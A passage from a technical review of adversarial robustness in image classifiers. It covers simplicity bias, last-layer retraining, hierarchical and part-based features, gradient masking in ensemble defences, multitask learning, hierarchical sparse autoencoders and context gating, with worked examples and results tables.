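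On CIFAR-10, the penalty left clean accuracy at about 93% and raised accuracy under PGD from 30.1% to 67.7%. This is weak evidence of robustness. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network kept less than 1% accuracy at 8/255, so the attack used here, which left an ordinary network with 30.1%, must have been much milder. Penalising the output may also flatten the gradients that PGD follows, and Pezeshki and colleagues tried no other kind of attack.

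A test with coloured digits gives clearer evidence about which cues the network learned. Colour agreed with the label for 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty, and 73.0% with training on grey images. When shown colours without digits, the penalised network scored 9.4%, exactly like the ordinary network, so it had still learned colour. It had also learned shape, which usually outweighed colour when the two disagreed. However, the researchers tuned the penalty on the test condition, which a practitioner usually cannot do.

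### A bias towards simple cues

Starvation favours whichever cue a network learns fastest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether the fastest-learned cue is also the simplest. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with it. A linear cue needs one piece, because its positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and its negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1. A five-slab cue needs four, because the two classes alternate in five bands.

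One dataset had 50 cues per example, one linear and 49 more complex ones with five slabs, and any single cue was enough to identify the class. To find out which cues a trained network relied on, researchers shuffled the values of some cues among the test examples, which removed their connection with the label. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex cues at once had no effect on its predictions and almost none on its scores. The result held for several architectures and with up to 249 complex cues. When the linear cue was removed from the data, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex cues, so they had enough capacity and examples to learn them.

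The team found the same behaviour with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs made no difference, although one of the architectures could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks may rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues are more reliable. In another dataset, the linear cue was right for only 95% of examples, while each seven-slab cue was right for all of them. Fully connected networks still used only the linear cue and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, which suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule. Exceptions strongly affect weight updates, but they do not guarantee that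 the network learns the intended cue.

Shah and colleagues proved that the bias occurs in a simplified version of the task, for networks with one hidden layer. The weights on the linear cue grow, while those on a three-slab cue stay close to their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, whose gradient is exactly zero once the margin is large enough, so starvation is complete in this setting. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial data, where features are easier to define. They define the bias more rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

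Relying on a single cue leaves a network with a smaller margin against adversarial examples. In the dataset with 50 cues, moving the linear cue by slightly more than 1 is always enough to flip the prediction of a network that uses only that cue. If a classifier averaged all 50 cues, an attacker would have to change many of them, and the L2 size of the change needed would grow roughly with the square root of the number of cues. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on most inputs. The linear cue accounted for 99.6% of the size of these perturbations, and in the image dataset the digit accounted for 99.3%. Networks with different architectures had essentially the same weak point, so an attack on one worked on the others.

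This vulnerability does not depend on overlap between features, because all the cues lie at right angles to each other. Separately trained networks may also rely on the same simple cue, which would be another reason why attacks transfer between them. But simple cues can be robust, as with the simple brightness rule for Nakkiran's black and white images, which withstands very large changes. A network becomes vulnerable when it relies on one cue with a small margin even though other cues are available.

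Adversarial training did not remove the bias on these datasets. When a dataset had several simple cues, networks trained this way combined them and became somewhat more robust, but they still ignored all the complex cues. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks failed in the same way.

### Retraining only the last layer

Shuffling a cue shows whether a network's answer depends on it, but not whether the representation contains it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) repeated the image experiment with a digit on top and another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck below. When the top digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on test images whose halves indicated different labels. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the last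 convolutional layer, using a set in which the halves indicated the same label in half of the images.

This probe recovered the ignored cue with high accuracy for the digits and the clothing. It did poorly only for cars and trucks, and even there it came close to the best possible accuracy once 1% of the training images broke the pattern. The total neglect that Shah and colleagues found therefore usually means that the cue is unused. The ignored cue seems to be missing, or at least not linearly readable, only when the simple cue is perfectly predictive and the ignored one is much harder.

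Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, is a more realistic case. Its images show land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions with different proportions of matches. The table gives the network's accuracy on the group where it did worst. A group is either a combination of bird and background or a kind of bird alone.

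| Matching backgrounds in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, all three networks recognised birds about equally well, even the one trained without mismatched birds and backgrounds. The class score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background, so a strong background score can outweigh a correct bird score, as colour outweighed shape in the worked example.

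This suggests a repair that takes little compute, which the team called deep feature reweighting. It trains the network in the ordinary way, then replaces the last layer with one fitted on a small set of held-out examples in which all groups are equally common, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The table compares this repair with Group DRO, which trains the whole network and gives extra weight to whichever group is doing worst.

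| Task (misleading cue) | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary → new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair in CelebA (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Contradictions in MultiNLI (words such as "never") | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments in CivilComments (groups mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

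Training a new last layer works about as well as retraining the whole network for the same purpose, so most of the recoverable information was already in the representation. Average accuracy falls because the misleading cue helps on typical examples.

The networks in this table were pretrained on large general datasets, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks in the digit experiments were not pretrained. The repair also needs held-out examples with group labels, so someone must already know which cue is misleading.

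Retraining only the last layer helped less on ImageNet. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture when it conflicts with shape, and a ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Some shape information was already available to the last layer, but the earlier layers had to change to make shape dominant. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite later work that found that which group of layers should be retrained depends on the kind of change in the data.

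More recent studies refine the method. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines how to weight the loss when retraining only the last layer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening makes probes less sensitive to misleading cues.

None of these figures measures accuracy under adversarial attack. A new last layer can rely less on a cue that an attacker can easily change, but it doesn't alter how the earlier layers respond to the pixels. If a tiny change to the image changes the bird feature as easily as the background feature, reweighting them will not make the network robust.

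### Several copies of one concept

A network can also contain and use information in disconnected copies, as in the fractured networks of Kumar and colleagues. Each of their networks draws a picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activity also forms a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds the image.

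Visitors to the Picbreeder website chose among 15 images, and the site bred the next generation from the networks that produced the chosen ones, adding neurons and connections over time. The researchers converted the evolved networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple into conventional layered networks. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random weights to reproduce each image, and the copies looked almost identical to the originals.

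The evolved skull network had left-right symmetry from its early layers onwards. The trained one built the two sides separately through twelve layers and became symmetrical only at its output. The main evidence comes from weight sweeps, in which the researchers varied one weight and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, single weights opened the mouth or closed one eye, and in the evolved apple, one weight swung the stem. In the trained networks, the sweeps distorted the picture, breaking its symmetry or changing several parts at once.

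Single neurons may be the wrong units to look at, since features can lie along other directions. Kumar and colleagues therefore also varied weights along random directions and plotted the principal components of each layer. The trained network's components looked slightly more orderly, but the contrast remained. Trained networks that used only ReLU neurons were also disorganised.

They attribute the fracture more to the pursuit of a fixed objective than to gradient descent itself. A loss that compares a picture with its target rewards getting each half right, but not using one mechanism for both. Picbreeder's users, who had no such target, came across symmetry long before anything looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. An earlier study supports this view. Researchers evolved networks to reproduce specific Picbreeder images, and those networks ended up with more neurons and connections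 than the originals.

The comparison favours the evolved networks in some ways. Each target picture was the output of a compact, orderly network, so an orderly solution certainly existed, which may not be true of a photograph. People had also chosen the images, and people like symmetry. Training on one picture does little to make gradient descent connect the two halves of a face, whereas training on thousands of different faces might do more. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as a future experiment.

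Their evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but its answers alone cannot show whether it learned a single procedure or just more special cases.

### Can gradient descent learn tidier representations?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that solving the problem does not require giving up gradient descent. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions to Picbreeder images, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

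Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the loss instead in *Are UFOs Real?*. Two of the four authors also wrote the original paper. The team trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the main network's activations to between two and four numbers and then reconstruct the activations from them. The main network learned to do its task while keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error low, which should favour simple, regular activity. The autoencoder learned only from the activations it already reconstructed best, so that it would not adapt to the irregular ones.

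With this addition, networks trained to draw the butterfly had more symmetrical neurons, though not from every random start. They also drew the butterfly's small body less accurately. One version had many near-duplicate neurons, so a network can have regular activity and still hold more than one copy of a concept.

The second test measured how soon a small transformer could solve division problems modulo 97 that were not in its training data. Networks usually memorise the training problems long before they can do this. The fastest version cut the median from 98,000 training steps to 8,000. In another version, a trained autoencoder cut it to 13,000 steps and one with fixed random weights cut it to 33,000. Much of the benefit in that version seems to come from squeezing activity into a few dimensions, since the random autoencoder had not learned what regular activity looks like.

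The main practical argument for tidier representations concerns later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that the evolved kind of network retains old abilities better when it learns something new.

Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Sheppard and colleagues tested adversarial robustness, and comparing matched pictures could not have revealed much about it. An evolved network and its trained copy return nearly the same colour for every pixel, so changing the input has nearly the same effect on both. The sweeps changed the weights, which an attacker who controls only the input cannot do. To test whether fracture makes networks brittle, researchers would need networks that agree on ordinary inputs but organise their features differently and can respond differently to inputs outside the training data.

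## Do hierarchical features make predictions sturdier?

Researchers have proposed two ways to organise features from the general to the specific. One is to train the network on several levels of detail, such as "animal", "dog" and "spaniel", or an object and its parts. The other is to analyse a trained network with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose latents form a hierarchy. Only the first can directly change how the network responds to an attack, because an SAE leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

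### Learning the coarse label first

*Nested Learning for Multi-Granular Tasks* (Achddou, Di Martino and Sapiro, 2020) builds classifiers that predict a coarse label first and then finer ones. The early layers compress the image to a short vector, which predicts the coarse label. Later layers combine this vector with more information from the image to produce a second short vector, which predicts a finer label. The extra information arrives through skip connections, which carry earlier activations past the compressed vector. Without them, the network would have to compute the finer vector from the coarse one alone, and it could not identify a dog from a vector that encodes only "animal".

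The network can also use its coarse output to correct its fine one. Suppose the fine output gives "lorry" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.2, while the coarse output gives "animal" 0.9 and "vehicle" 0.1. Cat has 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 of the fine output's animal probability, so its combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Lorry, the only vehicle, falls to 0.1. An attacker who wants the answer "lorry" now has to change the coarse output too.

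On handwritten digits, an attacker had to change each pixel more than twice as much to cause the same error rate in the nested network as in an ordinary one. Making 30% of the answers wrong, for example, took a change of 0.050 per pixel instead of 0.022. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss. PGD takes repeated small steps, so it can succeed where a single step overshoots or starts in a poor direction. The changes were also small for this dataset: if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.05 is a sixth of the limit commonly used to test adversarially trained digit classifiers.

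Achddou and colleagues also strengthened each attack until the network got the fine label wrong, then checked whether it still got the coarse label right. They used FGSM; a saliency attack, which changes the most influential pixels; and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that crosses the nearest decision boundary.

| Attack on the fine label | Coarse label still right, nested network | Coarse label still right, ordinary network |
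|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.8% | 25.2% |
| Saliency | 82.2% | 27.4% |
| DeepFool | 57.2% | 44.5% |

The advantage depends heavily on the attack, shrinking from 62 percentage points under FGSM to 13 under DeepFool. The comparison also favours the nested network because the attacks did not target its separate coarse output, whereas the ordinary network's coarse label follows from its fine one. The results suggest that an attack on the fine label can leave the coarse label intact, but an attacker who cares about the coarse label would target it directly.

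### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which hid the weaknesses of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks from gradient-based attacks, can also make a defence look stronger than it is. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 doesn't change which score is highest, so the network gives the same answers and is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of the top class is now so close to 1 that the computer usually rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged, so the network appears robust. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can divide the scores by 1,000 and attack as usual.

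Random noise in the network can have a similar effect, because each gradient then reflects one random draw. Steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding or sorting, can also have this effect. Researchers therefore expect a defence to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how it works. Such an attack may average the gradient over many random draws, or replace a step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth one while searching for a change to the input. The changed input is still tested against the original defence.

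Researchers can also test the attack itself. They retrain the network's last layer so that every test input has an adversarial example nearby, then run the attack on this altered network. If the attack misses these examples, it is too weak to show that the original network is robust. Nested learning has not passed such a test. Its networks rescale and combine their probabilities, but the published attacks were general-purpose.

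### An ensemble of scales and layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robustness close to the best results of the time without adversarial training. Its classifier receives four copies of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. The method also trains a separate classifier on each of many layers and combines their answers, because when an attack made a network mistake a dog for a car, the features in the intermediate layers still mostly resembled those of a dog.

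The combining rule, CrossMax, prevents one very confident layer from determining the result. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. For each class, it then takes one of the higher adjusted scores, such as the third highest, instead of the average.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy against AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%.

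Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. The random noise made the loss rise and fall sharply between neighbouring inputs, and CrossMax made the gradients even less useful. The original attack code passed only 60% of the checks with planted adversarial examples. The team then used the ensemble's public code to train it without adversarial training, and built a stronger attack in stages.

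| Attack, with changes up to 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + search with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and another adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

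Each figure comes from only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error. Replacing CrossMax during the search for attacks caused one of the largest drops, even though the finished attacks still had to fool the version with CrossMax. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from CrossMax making attacks harder to find. Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained versions because neither the models nor their training code was public.

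The attackers first reported that the ensemble's accuracy was near zero, but Fort discovered that their code mistakenly measured the 8/255 limit from the result of the previous round instead of the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. The table gives the corrected results. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the ensemble, under attacks that stayed within the limit. That is far below the original 48%, and a better attack could lower it further.

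Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count as errors. One changed the ensemble's answer from "house" to "road", and another from "sea" to "mountain". A lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly agreed with the new answers. Two pictures and a short list are weak evidence, but they raise the same problem as Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, where changing the image also changed the right answer.

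Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce patterns that people can recognise. Their ensemble is evidence against this. When an attack with no size limit starts from a blank image and targets "cat", it produces something like a cat, yet small attacks still make the ensemble misclassify most images.

### Recognising an object by its parts

Parts form a different hierarchy from categories, since a head is part of a dog but not a kind of dog. Recognizing parts could still help, because an attacker might have to disguise several of them to change the answer. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes ROCK, a model that outlines the parts of each possible object and scores how well they fit. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Sitawarin and colleagues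 instead passed the outlined parts to a small classifier. At the same level of robustness, their models were up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the baseline on unaltered images.

These results come from small datasets, and Sitawarin and colleagues distinguished only 11 broad categories. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that ROCK contains a step with no gradient, so its measured robustness may be too high.

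Li, Liu and colleagues tested the idea on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 100 images per class, and a model trained on these outlines labelled the parts in the remaining training images. The team then adversarially trained a ResNet-50 to predict both the object's class and its parts, using the network's internal features at three resolutions to predict the parts. After training, they removed the layers that predicted parts, so the final network has the same structure as the baseline and no extra step that could mask its gradients.

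| AutoAttack limit | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with parts |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| L2, 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| L1 (sum of all changes), 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% |

Adding parts raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the four attacks, more than sampling error would explain with 10,000 test images. But the baseline, which used no part labels, had already beaten the best earlier ResNet-50 by 2.2 points with a better training recipe. Adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness in both columns.

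The benefit also depends on the design. Three simpler versions, which used fewer resolutions or left out some of the connections between them, scored 36.9% to 37.1% at 4/255, worse than the network trained without parts. Using only the hand-labelled images for part training lowered the score to 33.0%. More detailed labels can help, as in the finer-label theorem of Li, Pan and colleagues, but a network does not become more robust just by learning them.

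### Does learning several tasks help?

A network can also learn different kinds of information about a scene, such as what each pixel shows and how far away it is. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that more tasks make a network harder to fool. Their theorem measures the attacker's effect on the average loss over M tasks. If the tasks' gradients have the same typical size and every pair has correlation c, the effect of a small attack is proportional to

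√((1 + (M − 1)c)/M)

When four tasks are unrelated, c is 0 and the effect is half as large as for one task, because a change that harms one task does little to the others on average. With a correlation of 0.5, the effect is 79% as large as for one task, and with identical gradients it is the same size.

The formula assumes that the attacker wants to damage all the tasks together. An attacker interested only in distance can follow the gradient for distance alone, so the cancellation offers no protection. Any benefit must then come from the features the network learned during training.

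Mao and colleagues tested this case with 11 tasks on indoor scenes. They trained 110 combinations of a main task and an auxiliary task, then attacked only the main task with 50 steps of PGD at a limit of 4/255. The auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 combinations, and the average improvement across all 110 was 10.2%. In street scenes, extra tasks also helped networks that already had adversarial training, raising the score for labelling pixels by 2.4 points under an attack aimed directly at that score.

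*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 935 combinations of tasks. It confirmed the benefit for L2 attacks but found no reliable benefit for L-infinity attacks at 8/255. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task versions of the larger networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, were more vulnerable than the single-task versions.

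The two groups may disagree partly because they measured success differently. Mao and colleagues compared performance under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues measured how much the error grew relative to the error on unaltered images. Suppose an attack raises one network's error from 0.20 to 0.60 and another's from 0.10 to 0.50. The second network is still more accurate under attack, but its error has grown fivefold instead of threefold, so it is more vulnerable by Ghamizi and colleagues' measure. This probably explains only part of the difference, since an extra task improved performance on unaltered images by just 4.7% on average in the earlier study.

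The weight given to the extra task also matters. Mao and colleagues gave it a tenth or a hundredth of the main task's weight, while Ghamizi and colleagues mostly weighted all tasks equally. When Ghamizi and colleagues adjusted the weights, robustness against PGD rose sharply, but adaptive attacks removed the gain. Mao and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, so part of their improvement could come from gradient masking.

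Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than their number, because adding a task that is easy to attack can make the whole network more vulnerable. *GAT* (2023) combines auxiliary tasks with adversarial training and reports 56.21% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, higher than eight other adversarial training methods. This again supports using extra tasks to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

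### Dictionaries with levels

Hierarchical SAEs address a different problem, called absorption, which can occur in an ordinary SAE when a specific latent takes over the role of a more general one and the general one stays inactive. They try to prevent this by changing either the training loss or the rules for which latents may be active.

A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in groups. Training requires the first group to reconstruct the activations alone, the first two groups to do so together, and so on. If the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the one for "short" is in a later group, the first group must reconstruct the activations for "short" without the "short" latent. This encourages the "starts with S" latent to stay active on that word. In tests on GPT-2 Small, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in standard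 ones.

The gated design of Muchane and colleagues attaches a small SAE to each general latent. The small SAE runs only when its parent latent is active, and may then add one specific latent, such as "corgi" under "dog". The training loss also includes a term for how well the general latents alone reconstruct the activations. On Gemma 2-2B, this design reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE with little extra computation. In one example, a latent for marriage had separate children for divorce and engagement.

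Cao and colleagues argue that joint activity is not enough to show that one latent is the parent of another. One of their latents responded to expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but it was also weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. A test based only on joint activity would classify the political latent as a child of the time latent. They therefore also require the directions of both latents to point towards the child concept, whose direction they estimate with a linear probe.

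Their tree-shaped SAE lets a child activate only when its parent does, and each added level must improve the reconstruction. Training periodically moves inactive children to other parents. In the GPT-2 Small tests, this SAE found more valid parent-child pairs than the other designs. It also reconstructed the activations better than the standard and Matryoshka SAEs, with about as little absorption as the Matryoshka SAE. But more of its latents never activated. In principle, the strict gate can also spread errors, because a parent that is wrongly inactive makes all its children inactive too.

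*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) compared six types of SAE on image representations, including Matryoshka and gated SAEs but not the tree-shaped one. Even standard SAEs had many latents that formed sensible groups. In one of the Matryoshka SAEs, a general latent for birds had more specific latents below it for different kinds of bird. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels.

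They also identified a milder problem, soft absorption, where the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. Matryoshka SAEs reduced the original, hard form but remained prone to the soft form. In the gated SAE, parents and children were active together by design, but their strengths were still poorly correlated. A dictionary can therefore correctly indicate that an image contains a bird while giving a misleading measure of how strongly the network represents "bird".

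The gated SAE did worst on meaning because its children were usually no more specific than their parents, unlike in the marriage example. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to it. For the other SAEs, Grandien and colleagues built the hierarchy after training and kept only latents that were often active together, at most about half of the total. The gated SAE had to include all 6,137 of its latents. The selection method also relies on joint activity, which Cao and colleagues showed can link unrelated concepts.

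A dictionary can affect predictions if researchers use it to build a new network. In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used a hierarchical SAE to discover concepts such as "red apple" under "apple", then trained a classifier to base its predictions on them. If a person corrects one of these concepts, the classifier updates its answer. The classifier identified bird species with 73% accuracy, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. The experiments tested accuracy and human corrections, but not resistance to attacks.

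### Which gains survive strong attacks

The evidence is strongest for combining part labels with adversarial training, although the gain is only one to three percentage points. The ensemble of scales and layers keeps some accuracy under adaptive attacks, but far less than originally claimed. The benefit of extra tasks depends on the tasks, the network and the type of attack. Nested learning still lacks a strong test.

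None of these studies measured feature overlap and robustness in the same hierarchical network, so even the gains that held up don't show that a hierarchy helps by reducing entanglement. A good first step would be to compare feature overlap in the two ResNet-50 networks of Li, Liu and colleagues, because they share a structure and differ mainly in whether they learned parts. If the angles between features were the same in both, the extra robustness would need another explanation.

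## Does choosing features by context help?

A hierarchy organises features, but all of them can still affect every prediction. Context gating uses the task, or the rest of the input, to select which features can affect a given prediction. A network that reads X-rays doesn't need features of birds or road signs, and if it switches them off, an attacker can't add up their small contributions. In theory this works well as long as the network switches off the right features, but it usually has to choose them from the same input that the attacker can change.

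### How much interference a gate removes

A gate multiplies the strength of each feature by gᵢ, which is 1 if the feature is admitted and 0 if it is blocked:

h = Σ gᵢaᵢvᵢ

In the earlier example of 100 features spread evenly through 20 dimensions, the best attack moved one feature's readout by 2.24 times the attack's own L2 size. The figures below continue that example and are also calculated for this reference. Suppose the gate admits the target feature and 19 others. The squared overlap between the target and each other feature averages 4/99, so the largest shift per unit of attack is

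√(1 + 19 × 4/99) ≈ 1.33

| Features admitted | Largest shift per unit of attack | Largest shift for an attack of size 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 20, at right angles to each other | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The middle rows hold only if the admitted features overlap with the target by an average amount. If they overlap more, more interference would remain.

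The last row needs no extra dimensions. If the 100 features fall into five fixed groups of 20, each group can use all 20 dimensions, with its directions at right angles. The five groups together are still evenly spread, but only features from different groups overlap. A gate that admits one group at a time therefore removes all the interference. But features needed together must be in the same group. A feature such as "red" is useful in many contexts, so the network would need copies of it in several groups, which is the scattering described earlier.

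The gate must also act before the features enter the shared representation. If the network adds up all 100 features and only then ignores 80 of the readouts, h still contains the contributions of those 80 features, and the largest shift in the target's readout is still 2.24 times the size of the attack.

### Attacking the gate

When the network computes the gate from the input, an attacker can either shift a readout or make the gate let through the wrong features, so the network is only as robust as the weaker of the readout and the gate.

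Suppose the gate adds up the feature strengths in each of the five groups and admits the group with the highest total. The network detects a feature if its readout is above 0.3. One feature is present at strength 1, and the attacker wants the network to miss it. As in the original example, the attacker may raise or lower any strength.

With no gate, the attacker must lower the readout by 0.7, which takes an attack of size 0.7/2.24, or 0.31. Behind a gate that always admits the right group, the attack must have size 0.70. But the attacker can attack the gate instead, by lowering all 20 strengths in the right group by 0.025 and raising all 20 in another group by 0.025. This closes the gap of 1 between the two totals, and any further push makes the gate block the feature that is present. This attack has size 0.025 × √40, or 0.16. The table also shows the case where five features of the right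 group are present at strength 1.

| Smallest attack that hides the target | One feature present | Five features present |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| On the readout, behind the gate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| On the gate | 0.16 | 0.79 |

Adding the gate makes the network easier to fool when one feature is present. When five are present, there is so much evidence about the context that the readout is easier to attack than the gate, and adding the gate more than doubles the size of the attack needed. Like the averaging neuron of Li, Pan and colleagues, this gate is fragile because it adds up many tiny changes, so a gate that ignored weak features would be harder to flip.

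A trusted external cue prevents an attacker who controls only the image from changing the gate. For example, a hospital's software could specify that every image is a chest X-ray. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) also distinguishes gates set by an external cue from gates that depend on the network's own activity. But such a cue is often unavailable. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that such methods often assume the network is always given its task, and that inferring the context has proved difficult even without an attacker.

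### Gates set by a task cue

Much of the evidence for externally set gates concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, trained a network on 100 versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Each version scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way. For each version, they silenced a random 80% of the hidden units, using the same selection in training and testing.

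Each layer had 2,000 units, of which 400 were active for any one task, and two tasks shared about 80 active units on average. Learning a new task therefore left most of the weights used for an old one unchanged. The researchers also tried weight stabilisation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy after 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% |
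| Gating alone | 61.4% |
| Stabilisation alone | 82.3% |
| Stabilisation, with the task's identity as an extra input | 89.6% |
| Stabilisation and gating | 95.4% |

Gating alone was worse than stabilisation alone, but the two together worked best. Some of the improvement over stabilisation alone may come from telling the network which task it is doing, since that raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points without gating. After 500 tasks, the combination still reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for stabilisation alone.

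A smaller experiment in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* had a similar result. The researchers set the gates by hand so that each hidden unit was favoured in one of two tasks and suppressed in the other, and the network no longer forgot the first task while learning the second. An ordinary network trained on both tasks mixed together learned to divide its units this way by itself.

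These experiments show that a reliable cue can keep tasks from interfering with each other, even when the gates are random. But this interference is between weight changes made at different times. Interference between features of a single input is a different problem, so a network that resists forgetting won't necessarily resist adversarial attacks.

### Keeping only the strongest units

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a gate that depends entirely on the input. In each layer, it keeps the k largest activations, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. They wanted to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than to eliminate them, though the gate might also be expected to stop many weak contributions from adding up.

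Suppose the last unit admitted has an activation of 0.501 and the next has 0.499. A tiny change to the input can swap them, and the output jumps because the next layer now receives a signal from a different unit. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small changes to the input almost always alter the set of admitted units. The gradient describes the network's behavior only while that set stays the same, so an attacker learns little from it.

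The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under the most damaging attack they tried.

| Training | Units kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all positive ones (ReLU) | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | top 10% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | all positive ones (ReLU) | 83.5% | 43.6% |
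| Adversarial | top 10% | 78.9% | 50.7% |

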